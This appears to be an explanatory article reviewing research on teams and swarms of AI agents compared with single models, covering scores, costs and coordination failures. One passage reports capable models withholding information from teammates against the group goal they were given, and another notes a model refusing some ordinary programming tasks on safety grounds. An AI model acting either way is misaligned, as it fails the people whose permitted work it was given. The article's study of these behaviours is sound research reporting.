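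Cases where the weaker model never finds the answer are the hardest to recognise. Gemma 2B, a very small model, solved only 0.02% of competitive programming problems on a single attempt, but 7.1% in 10,000 attempts. Models from the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion weights, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

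Training can also make a capable model miss answers it might otherwise have found. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes how common training methods leave a model with only a few strategies, so on some problems it has only a tiny chance of trying the right one. If hundreds of attempts fail using the same approach, a buyer should try a different model or different instructions before paying for more attempts.

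## Can a team of small models beat a single large one?

Unlike copies that vote or make separate attempts, members of a team can build on one another's work, so a team might solve problems that none of its members would solve alone. Several recent studies have compared teams of small models with a larger model. The teams often came close to the larger model's score and sometimes beat it, but teamwork is rarely the only possible explanation. A team may have used more tokens, or had tools that the larger model lacked. The larger model may also have scored so close to the maximum that the test couldn't fully measure its ability.

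### A lead agent with three helpers

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of copies of Qwen3 8B with one copy of Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many weights. The team's lead agent plans the work and can call on three helpers. One searches the web, one writes and runs code, and one opens files. The helpers can't talk to each other. After each step, the system adds a short record to a shared memory, and the lead agent works from these records instead of rereading the full history.

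The 32B model had the same tools, but no helpers or shared memory. In the table, the single models and the team's lead agent all reasoned in writing before acting. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Questions | 8B alone with tools | 8B team | 32B alone with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research tasks with tools) | 165 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
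| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 200 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 200 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The team beat the 32B model only on AIME, where it solved six more problems, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The two tied on GAIA, but the 8B model alone came within two questions of the 32B model.

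The AIME win didn't come from teamwork either, because the lead agent called no helpers on those problems. The score rose to 60% without the coding helper but fell to 36.7% without the shared memory, the same as the 8B model scored with no tools. The improvement therefore came from one copy writing an analysis and then working from its own notes. The results were similar on GPQA, where the lead agent called helpers only five times in the whole test and the score fell eight points without the memory. The 32B model might also have improved if it could have kept notes in the same way.

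Extra computation can't explain the team's results. On the same two chips, the team took an average of 8.5 seconds per question and the 32B model took 34.3. But the 8B model working alone took 24.8 seconds, so most of the time saved came from the team's design rather than its smaller model. An agent working alone rereads everything it has done at every step, while the team's lead agent reads a short summary. The 32B model got most questions wrong on four of the five tests, so the tests weren't too easy for it.

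Żywot and colleagues also varied the sizes of the lead agent and the helpers on GAIA. With an 8B lead agent that reasoned before acting, the team scored 23.0% with 1.7B helpers, 23.0% with 8B helpers and 23.6% with 32B helpers. Making the helpers 19 times larger led to only one more correct answer. The researchers concluded that the lead agent's capacity matters more than the helpers'.

The evidence that reasoning by the lead agent improves the team's score is stronger than the evidence that a larger lead agent does. Letting the 8B lead agent reason raised the score from 12.7% to 23.0%, while moving to a 32B lead agent brought only moderate gains. When every agent reasoned and the helpers were 8B models, the larger lead agent did slightly worse than the smaller one (21.2% versus 24.8%). The helpers had simple jobs, such as running a search or opening a spreadsheet. Weak helpers might limit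 a team more if each had to write part of a program.

### A small model working in turns

The best-known result in favor of small models is in programming. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi et al., 2026) reported that copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, scored 92.4% on 100 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model from Anthropic, scored 90.4%.

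The name is short for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans", but the number of copies varies. They work one after another, although some accounts describe five working as a team. Qwen3.8-27B needed about 6.5 calls per problem on average, each to a fresh copy that had access only to what earlier copies had left in a shared folder.

One copy acts as manager and writes a short plan with three to six tasks. A second copy, a worker, lists possible approaches and likely difficulties without writing any code. The manager then chooses the next task, and a fresh worker carries it out and updates the notes and the program. If the problem comes with runnable sample tests, the system runs the program on them and sends the manager the result. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

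The table shows the average over five runs and what one run through all 100 problems cost.

| Model | One call | With the method | Cost of single calls | Cost with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
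| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | Not tested | $61.11 | Not tested |

The two-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Fable 5 is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.88), so a different hundred problems could easily reverse it. The small model, with the method, matched Fable 5 on this test but can't be said to have beaten it. The data make it unlikely that the small model with the method is more than about a point worse than a single call to Fable 5.

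Which of the two scores higher depends on the grading. LiveCodeBench's own grader put Fable 5 ahead, 87.4% to 84.4%. Gao and colleagues found that the grader repeatedly gave some programs the first line of their input, and that it accepted only one answer to four problems with several valid answers. Correcting these faults added three points to Fable 5's score and eight to the small model's, which put the small model about two points ahead. The corrections look justified, but each changed the scores by more than the remaining gap. Fable 5 also produced no program in nine of its 500 attempts, six of them because it refused on safety grounds. Counting only attempts that produced a program, it scored 92.1%.

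Fable 5 scored above 90%, which left less than ten points for the small model to beat it by and little room to measure what a stronger model can do. A harder set of problems might show a difference between them.

The two sides had different tools and budgets. The small model's manager had sample tests for 73 of the 100 problems, whereas Fable 5 had one call and could not run its program. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 186,000 tokens per problem, roughly 15 times as many as Fable 5's 12,000. Their costs were much closer, at 48 cents per problem for Qwen3.8-27B and 61 cents for Fable 5, and a 28% rise in the price of Qwen3.8-27B would eliminate its cost advantage. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare how much computation the two used, because the company hasn't said how large Fable 5 is.

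The result for Qwen3.8 Flash Next is better evidence for using the cheap model. Its 2.6-point lead over Fable 5 could also be luck, but it cost less than a tenth as much. The saving was smaller with the two GPT-5.6 models, where Luna with the method did about as well as a single call to Terra for less than half the price.

Fable 5 would probably improve with the method too, but Gao and colleagues did not test this because of the cost. They tested Claude Opus 5, another strong Anthropic model, with an earlier version of the method that couldn't run the sample tests. Its score rose from 88% to 95% in a single run, the highest score in the study. If such methods also help strong models, a buyer who can afford it may get the best results by using one with the stronger model.

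### Why working in turns helps weaker models

Part of the gain for Qwen3.8-27B came from stopping it before its reasoning became unproductive. It reached the 128,000-token limit in 150 of its 500 single calls, and in a run with a higher limit it repeated one phrase 7,743 times. On one problem it found the right approach, then spent 250,000 tokens checking special cases and never wrote a program. With the method, it put the same approach into the plan and finished in five calls.

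The method solved 28 of the 35 attempts in which a single call had produced no program, which accounts for only 5.6 of the 25.6 points gained. The rest could have come from planning, the sample tests or the extra tokens, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It would have helped to give a single copy of Qwen3.8-27B as many tokens as the method used, enough for about two and a half separate attempts, and use the sample tests to choose among them.

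Working from shared notes can also hurt performance. Qwen3.6-35B, with its written reasoning switched off, fell from 35% to 27% in one run. On one problem, the first worker considered a shortcut that had worked for a single call, but rejected it as too risky. The later workers inherited a slower plan and added a mistake. Kimi K3, a much larger model, gained nothing from shared notes when its reasoning was on.

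An outside reproduction supports the method more than it supports the comparison with Fable 5. *¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* (Blanco, 2026) describes how developers of a tool called memdoor ran the first ten problems five times each. Their version solved 9.8 of the ten on average, compared with 9.6 for the original method and 8.0 for a single call to Fable 5. The 50 runs cost $35.79, and a typical run took 40 minutes. Ten problems are too few to settle a difference of about two problems, since Fable 5 scored 80% on these ten but 90% on the full hundred.

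In *AI Data Analysis*, Ye (2026) also found larger gains for weaker models, using three models and 126 questions about a company database with 65 tables. Each model either wrote a single query immediately or worked in rounds, running and correcting queries with a file of notes about the database. Only one copy worked at a time, so this study also tested repeated work rather than a team.

| Model | One attempt | Rounds with notes |
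|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 48% to 54% | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.8% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.3% | 91.3% |

The weakest model gained the most points, but it also had the most room to improve. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 each eliminated around 60% of their errors, while DeepSeek eliminated about 30%. Ye had based the notes on DeepSeek's mistakes, so they may have suited the other models less well.

Even with all this help, GLM-5.1 scored six points lower than DeepSeek did in a single attempt, and it probably used far more tokens. DeepSeek used about 275,000 tokens per question when working in rounds, compared with 10,000 to 16,000 in a single attempt. If GLM-5.1 used a similar number in rounds, it would have to cost roughly a twentieth as much per token to match the price of DeepSeek's single attempt. GLM-5.2 in rounds beat DeepSeek's single attempt, but its lead disappeared when DeepSeek also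 worked in rounds.

Ye advises people who want consistent results on a small budget to choose a stronger model over more rounds. GLM-5.1 was right in some runs and wrong in others on 26.2% of the questions, compared with 9.5% for DeepSeek. Ye gives no prices, so the study doesn't measure which option is cheaper, but the token counts also favor the stronger model.

On two other databases, Ye found that adding notes to a single attempt raised DeepSeek's score by 8.5 and 12.8 points, and working in rounds added a further 11.3 and 7.4. About half of the improvement therefore came from written information about the databases, which any model could use without extra rounds.

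### A stronger lead agent with weaker helpers

A buyer can also combine stronger and weaker models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 team in which Claude Opus 4, the stronger model, leads copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. The lead agent plans the research and gives three to five helpers separate questions to investigate in parallel. They send back their findings, and the lead agent decides whether more research is needed.

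On Anthropic's internal research test, the team outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, but the team presumably scored nearly twice as high. If the maximum was 100%, Opus 4 alone can't have scored more than 53%, so it had a lot of room to improve. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team split the work among its helpers and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

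Extra tokens are a much better explanation than a lack of tools, since the single agent could search too. Anthropic says its single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

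Anthropic published no result for Opus 4 alone with four times its usual token budget. But a single agent might not be able to use that much, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. In this system, the lead agent loses earlier text beyond 200,000 tokens. Each helper has its own allowance and passes on only what matters, so dividing the work helps the team use the extra tokens by letting it read far more than any one copy could.

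The result can't show that weak models beat a strong one, because the strong model led the team. To show that, Anthropic would have needed to test a team made up only of Sonnet 4 models. Anthropic also found that replacing Sonnet 3.7 with the stronger Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

The helpers also needed careful instructions. When the lead agent told them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. In 2025 Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for such teams, because less of the work can be done in parallel.

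### Calling the large model only when needed

*AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the arrangement and has the small model handle most of the task. The large model plans the first few steps and then hands over to the small one. At each step, the model in charge checks whether it is making progress. If the small model's check indicates that it is stuck, the large model takes over for a few steps, or for longer if the trouble continues.

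On 289 questions that required research on the Chinese-language web, a model with 7 billion weights got 18.3% right, one with 38 billion got 34.6%, and a combination of the two got 33.9%. The combination was also 1.36 times as fast as the large model. On 866 expert mathematics questions, it scored 21.1%, compared with 23.3% for the large model, and was 2.3 times as fast. On the web questions, combining a second pair of models closed about three-quarters of the gap between the small and large models, scoring 22.5% compared with 25.5% for the large model.

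The combination never beat the large model in these tests, so its benefit is speed. Choosing when to call for help matters a lot. When the researchers switched between the 7B and 38B models at random, the score on the web questions was only 22.3%. Without help, the small model needed about 22 steps, compared with 17 for the large one, because it pursued approaches that led nowhere. On a difficult question, it could be slower than the large model despite being faster at each step.

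The two models in AgentCollab take turns on one job, so AgentCollab, like GVS5H, isn't a swarm. It is probably the more useful design for someone who already has access to a strong model and wants to use it less. Anthropic's arrangement suits jobs that require more reading than fits in the context window of one copy of even the best model.

### Training copies to cooperate

All the models so far got their roles from instructions. Training them together might help small models work together much better. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (Burtenshaw and Rasul, 2026), published on the AI platform Hugging Face in November, gives an example in which the training takes about five hours on two high-end chips and costs only about $50.

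Four agents share one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each receives only a number from 1 to 99 and its teammates' names. The agents have to exchange messages until one of them can submit all four numbers in the right order. Training rewards the whole team for a correct list and subtracts a penalty for the tokens the team used.

The team's success rate rose from 6.6% to 82.3% over 75 rounds of training, according to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the experiment. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems it had not trained on. It used about 8,000 tokens per problem, down from 13,000.

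Training worked far better here than repeated attempts. With eight attempts at each problem, the untrained team solved 37.5% of them, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. That is close to the 42% expected from eight independent attempts with a 6.6% success rate each. The trained team solved more than twice as many problems as the untrained team with a thirteenth of the tokens. Someone with only a few problems to solve would also have to count the compute used for training.

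The experiment measures how well agents learn to share information that the researchers deliberately split among them, so it doesn't show whether a team is better than a single agent. The task resembles the hidden profiles that Stasser and Titus gave to students. An agent with only one of the four numbers can't solve it, however capable it is, while an agent with all four would only have to sort them. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), reports that a later part of the series will use tasks one agent can do alone, and compare that agent with a team on the same budget.

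## What does coordination cost as a team grows?

Agents in a team have to share what they have learned, wait for one another's results and combine their work. An agent working alone can spend that time and computation on the task. Researchers can measure how much a team loses to coordination by comparing it with a single agent that has the same model, tools and budget.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 combinations of model, test and team design. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all are now more than a year old. The six tests used tasks that require tools and many steps, such as searching the web or fixing software. In the main experiment, every agent in a team was a copy of the model used as the single agent, so the results show how much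 teamwork itself helps or hurts.

### Five ways to arrange the agents

The table shows the average number of turns each of the five arrangements took per task. In a turn, a model reasons and responds once.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 |
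| Peers | Three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree | 26.1 |
| Lead agent | A lead agent directs three helpers for up to five rounds and combines their results | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs helpers, who can also message each other | 44.3 |

An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) says that every arrangement had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per task, but the teams probably used more computation than single agents. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while three helpers taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. Single agents also achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as lead-agent teams, although both solved about the same share of tasks. If the teams did use more computation, their gains are less impressive, and a shortage of computation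 is less likely to explain their losses.

### Large gains in finance, large losses in planning

Teams did much better than single agents on one test and much worse on another. The scores below are averages across the models.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead agent) | About 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts online) | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | About 21% (independent) |
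| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | About 56% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (lead agent) |

The gain in finance is 80.8% in relative terms, and the worst loss in Minecraft is 70%. Averaged across all tests and team designs, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents. The last two tests had only 20 tasks each, so their small differences mean little.

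The agents' logs help explain the two extremes. A single agent answering a question about a merger searched the news, then looked at company filings, then spent five more turns exploring one thing after another without covering enough of the topic. In a team, one agent could study news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations, without needing each other's results. The lead agent then combined their findings.

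In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks on the grid and crafting the item. The lead-agent team assigned one helper to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third helper did anything useful.

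Messages between agents also lose information. A single agent can use its whole history, but an agent that receives a helper's summary can use only what the summary contains. If the token budget is fixed, writing and reading these messages leaves fewer tokens for the task. Both problems are minor when three agents research separate topics, but serious when each step depends on exactly what happened in the one before.

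### How far mistakes spread

Kim and Liu (2026) reported in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while a lead agent limited this to 4.4. The factor was 7.8 for peers and 5.1 for hybrid teams.

The figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already failed on 53% of tasks. Independent teams failed on 63%, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. Kim and colleagues give a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for this simpler measure.

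A lead agent caught some kinds of mistake. Single agents failed to use facts they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for lead-agent teams. Contradictions occurred in 12% to 19% of cases with single agents and 9% with lead-agent teams. But teams made mistakes that a single agent can't make, such as misreading a message or giving two agents conflicting jobs. These occurred in 1.8% of cases with a lead agent and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communication.

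The independent teams' results are poor evidence of what separate attempts can achieve, because their answers were never voted on or tested.

### Why better agents gain less from a team

Kim and colleagues found that a team was unlikely to help once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A team can only improve on the tasks that a single agent would fail, but it has to coordinate on all of them. As the single agent gets better, the team has fewer tasks to improve on and the same coordination overhead.

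The researchers checked the threshold on 16 combinations of model and test from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 94% of them, it correctly predicted whether a team would help. They call it "a practical selection rule" and don't claim it holds universally.

That caution is justified because the threshold may partly reflect the choice of tests. Finance was harder for a single agent than Minecraft, but it was also easier to divide. WorkBench doesn't fit the rule well, since peers scored 3.5 points higher than single agents that already solved 62.9% of the tasks.

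The statistics are also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The researchers reran their analysis to account for similarities among results from the same test. As expected, teams still did well on tasks where single agents did well. But the term that directly measures whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). A firm answer either way would be hard to get from only six tests.

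Results for three newer models on the same web-search test are easier to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the questions alone and 48% with its best team design. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The two Gemini models did worse alone but gained far more from teamwork, and caught up with GPT-5.2. These gains are somewhat exaggerated because each is for the best of four team designs, chosen after the results were in.

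The first version of the study was more favourable to teams. In January, Kim and Liu wrote that smarter models would accelerate the need for multi-agent systems, whereas the journal article warns that capable models can stop benefiting from collaboration. The largest gain and loss hardly changed between versions. The first version covered 180 combinations on four tests, before the researchers added the two programming tests, and its statistical model explained 51% of the variation in scores, compared with 37% in the journal version. In both versions, the statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for checking. For the three newer AI models, however, it always predicted that the hybrid design would be best, and that design never was.

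### Larger teams and mixed teams

Kim and colleagues also estimated that a team of *n* agents takes 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns in total, which is about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Each of the ten agents would take about 16 turns, compared with seven for an agent working alone. They concluded that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little computation left for their own reasoning.

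Their own experiment with larger teams, of up to nine agents, suggests a less strict limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while lead-agent teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. This fits the idea that a weaker model can benefit from more copies, but results from two models are weak evidence.

The researchers also mixed strong and weak models on 100 web-search questions. A team with GPT-5 as both lead agent and helpers scored 34%. Replacing only the helpers with the much cheaper GPT-5 nano lowered the score to 19%, and replacing only the lead agent lowered it to 21%. Żywot and colleagues found that the size of the helpers hardly mattered, but their helpers had simpler jobs.

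Weak members hurt peer teams less. One copy of GPT-5 debating with two copies of GPT-5 nano scored 51%, about the same as three copies of GPT-5 (50%). A buyer might save money by replacing some strong copies with weak ones, as long as at least one strong copy remains and the others accept its answers.

### Six published designs and a single agent

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares six published team designs with a single agent, using GPT-4.1 throughout. The researchers ran each design three times on 3,302 problems from ten tests, and once on the 165 research tasks in GAIA.

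| Design | Ten tests | Tokens, compared with the single agent | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | 35.8% |

The token column refers to the ten tests. The researchers set common step limits but did not equalize token use. The three designs at the bottom may therefore have scored lower partly because they used less computation, but that does not explain ChatEval's score.

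Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, beat the single agent on the ten tests. About two-thirds of its extra correct answers came from one collection of reasoning puzzles, and without that collection its lead would have been just over one point. On GAIA it did slightly worse than the single agent. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and assigns it to others, did best there and used 28% fewer tokens than the single agent. That result comes from a single run, but it agrees with the finding that a lead agent is useful for research that divides into parts.

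In LLM-Debate, several copies propose answers and respond to one another before settling on one. It gained nearly ten points on one programming test but lost 21 on competition mathematics. Kim and colleagues cite research by Smit and others in which debate didn't reliably beat methods that use a single model, such as asking it several times and taking the most common answer.

Discussion can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run. The discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and only six wrong answers into right ones. In one case, agents still had the right answer in their replies, but it did not reach the final output.

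### Planners, checkers and missing paperwork

Many teams have one agent that plans and another that checks the result. *TeamBench* (2026) enforced these roles by giving the planner, the worker and the checker different permissions. In tests of 13 models, teams rarely outperformed single agents on average, and the checkers accepted many failing submissions.

*Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs by six models on 28 tasks and found no clear advantage for teams over single agents with the same information, once it dropped a grading requirement for a written sign-off. Teams then passed 36.0% of the tasks and single agents 31.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). With the requirement, teams passed 35.4% and single agents only 15.9%, mostly because single agents often left out the sign-off, which is normally the checker's job.

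Removing the planner or the checker from a team still lowered its score by 11 to 14 points. Once a job is divided among specialists, each one matters, even if a single agent with all the information would have done nearly as well.

### What a team costs with current models

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell models that can start their own helpers. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications, each working alone or with up to five helpers at once. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons, and each model ran at both medium and maximum effort. The score is the share of checks the finished applications passed.

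| Model and effort | Alone: score | Alone: cost | Team: score | Team: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | $1.22 | 84.9% | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | $4.82 | 90.4% | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | $4.08 | 91.2% | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | $23.77 | 93.2% | $122 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The only statistically significant gain was 7.3 points for Sol at medium effort, whose single-agent score was the lowest of the four. Kim and colleagues would predict this pattern, although every score was far above their 45% threshold.

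In the same table, a maximum-effort team of Sol, the weaker model, cost more than twice as much as a single copy of Opus, the stronger one, at medium effort and scored about one point lower. Sol's medium-effort team cost about a dollar less per application than that copy of Opus but scored 6.6 points lower. It finished in 12 minutes, while Opus took 20, so it could suit someone who cares more about speed and price than about a few points in score. Vals AI ran each setup only once and tested only web applications.

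Most of the extra money went to rereading, because each helper has its own copy of the specification and its own notes, and the system sends both to the model again at every call. In Opus's maximum-effort teams, the helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for Opus working alone.

Teams also lost time when agents had to wait for one another. Sol's lead agent divided the work within minutes, and at maximum effort its team took 28 minutes, compared with 38 for a single agent. Opus's lead agent usually wrote a plan for how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, each of which had to wait for the one before. At maximum effort, its team took 174 minutes, compared with 75 for a single agent.

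### Teams as networks of computers

Engineers have dealt with similar problems for decades in distributed systems, in which many computers work on one job. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) used the theory of these systems to predict how AI teams would behave.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave programming jobs to teams of one to five copies of a model. Agents could do 90% of the work in parallel in some jobs, and 50% or 20% in others. By Amdahl's law, five agents can finish these jobs at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one agent. Even on the most parallel job, the measured speed-ups were well below the limit. This result alone is weak support for the theory, since Amdahl's law only sets a maximum and a badly run team would also stay below it.

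The theory's predictions about organisation are more informative. In half of the experiment, each agent received its tasks in advance. In the other half, the agents chose their own tasks and discussed who would do what. Teams with assigned tasks typically worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while self-organising teams were typically slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed.

Mieczkowski and colleagues traced much of the difference to conflicting edits. Sometimes two agents changed the same file at once, and one silently erased the other's work. Agents also sometimes rewrote a file that a teammate had already finished, or started on a part of the program before the code it depended on existed. Self-organising teams failed a median of 19 software tests while working, compared with four for teams with assigned tasks.

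They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked but finished nothing. This gets worse as a team grows because more pairs of agents can talk to each other. Five agents who all talk to each other form ten pairs, and 50 form 1,225. If the 50 report only to a lead agent, there are just 50 links, though the lead agent may become the bottleneck.

Assigning tasks in advance can cause delays, as the theory also predicted, because the other agents have to wait if one is slow. In a self-organising team, a faster agent can take over unfinished work. The slowest agent typically finished 2.6 seconds behind the average in teams with assigned tasks and 1.4 seconds behind in self-organising ones. These delays mattered much less than conflicting edits.

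On the most sequential jobs, where tasks had to be done in order, teams with assigned tasks used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but worked only 1.13 times as fast. The researchers knew in advance which tasks depended on others. In most real projects, someone has to discover this during the work, so a lead agent will sometimes assign tasks in the wrong order.

### Eighty agents building a game

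Anthropic tested larger groups on a less orderly project, giving 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. The agents shared a discussion forum and a code repository. They proposed changes to the game, which then had to be merged into the main version.

As the groups grew, they merged a smaller share of their proposals, and the drop was steepest for two older models. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but most never made it into the game. Proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

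Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line of models, had agents that shared files and still merged most of their changes. A stronger model therefore isn't necessarily better at coordinating.

Identical copies also duplicated each other's choices. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. Assigning roles in advance or making one agent the chief executive made little difference to the results, and all the games were bad, whichever model built them. A lead agent had helped in the studies by Kim and Mieczkowski, but the jobs in those studies were smaller and easier to divide.

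*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that even two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

### Agents that keep facts to themselves

Even agents that don't edit the same files need to share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a hidden profile task, in which they had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. As in the student experiments, the facts that all the agents knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them.

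A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. When four copies of a model each held a quarter of the private facts, groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model, were right about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Mythos 5 lost much less accuracy than most of the other models did, so a stronger model may be more useful in a team than its individual score suggests.

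*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found the reverse when it told groups of agents to maximise the whole group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from other agents even though they lost nothing by helping, which resembles social loafing in people.

The researchers distinguished a lack of ability from a lack of cooperation by automating one side of the agents' communication. Clear communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked ability, while small rewards for sharing information helped models that had withheld it. An operator can't assume that a stronger model will need less help with teamwork.

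### Changing the organisation but not the model

Some of these problems come from bad organisation, which an operator can fix without paying for a better model. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) used research on human organisations to design a team of agents for solving difficult mathematics problems. They tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in the ArXivMath collection. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and the new design solved 78%.

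Agents that work together tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early, so the design makes them explore alternatives first and then has a team check each promising answer. The improvement from eight problems to 18 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few problems. It shows how much organisation can matter for a strong model, but not whether a weaker model with the same organisation could catch up.

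Lattimer and colleagues also ran the same ten agents on a set of tasks called ProgramLab, either as one group or as several separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task, so an operator would have to try both on each new kind of work.

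## What have the largest swarms achieved?

Most of the teams described so far had fewer than ten agents. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported on much larger swarms, from a few dozen agents to 10,000, which searched real software for security flaws and worked on famous problems in mathematics. The results are impressive, but most of these runs had no control group, and they used some of the strongest models available, so we can only infer from the details how much the number of agents contributed.

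### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic usually searches for security flaws by having each agent work alone on a different piece of code. In August, it reported an alternative in which 45 agents received identical instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. The agents chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new.

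A swarm of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while independent Mythos agents found 21. This 13-fold difference can't be attributed to coordination alone, because the swarm used about four times as many tokens and could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. The independent agents had to search each project's core directories, and about half of the swarm's flaws were outside them.

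| Search | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 310,000 |
| Swarm, all flaws | 266 | 27 million | 102,000 |
| Swarm, core directories only | About 133 | 27 million | About 203,000 |

Adjusting for token use cuts the swarm's advantage from 13 times to three. Also counting only flaws in the core directories cuts it to about 1.5 times, which Anthropic describes as comparable. That last figure slightly understates the swarm's advantage because it includes tokens spent searching other directories. But the other side found only 21 flaws, so the remaining gap could also be luck.

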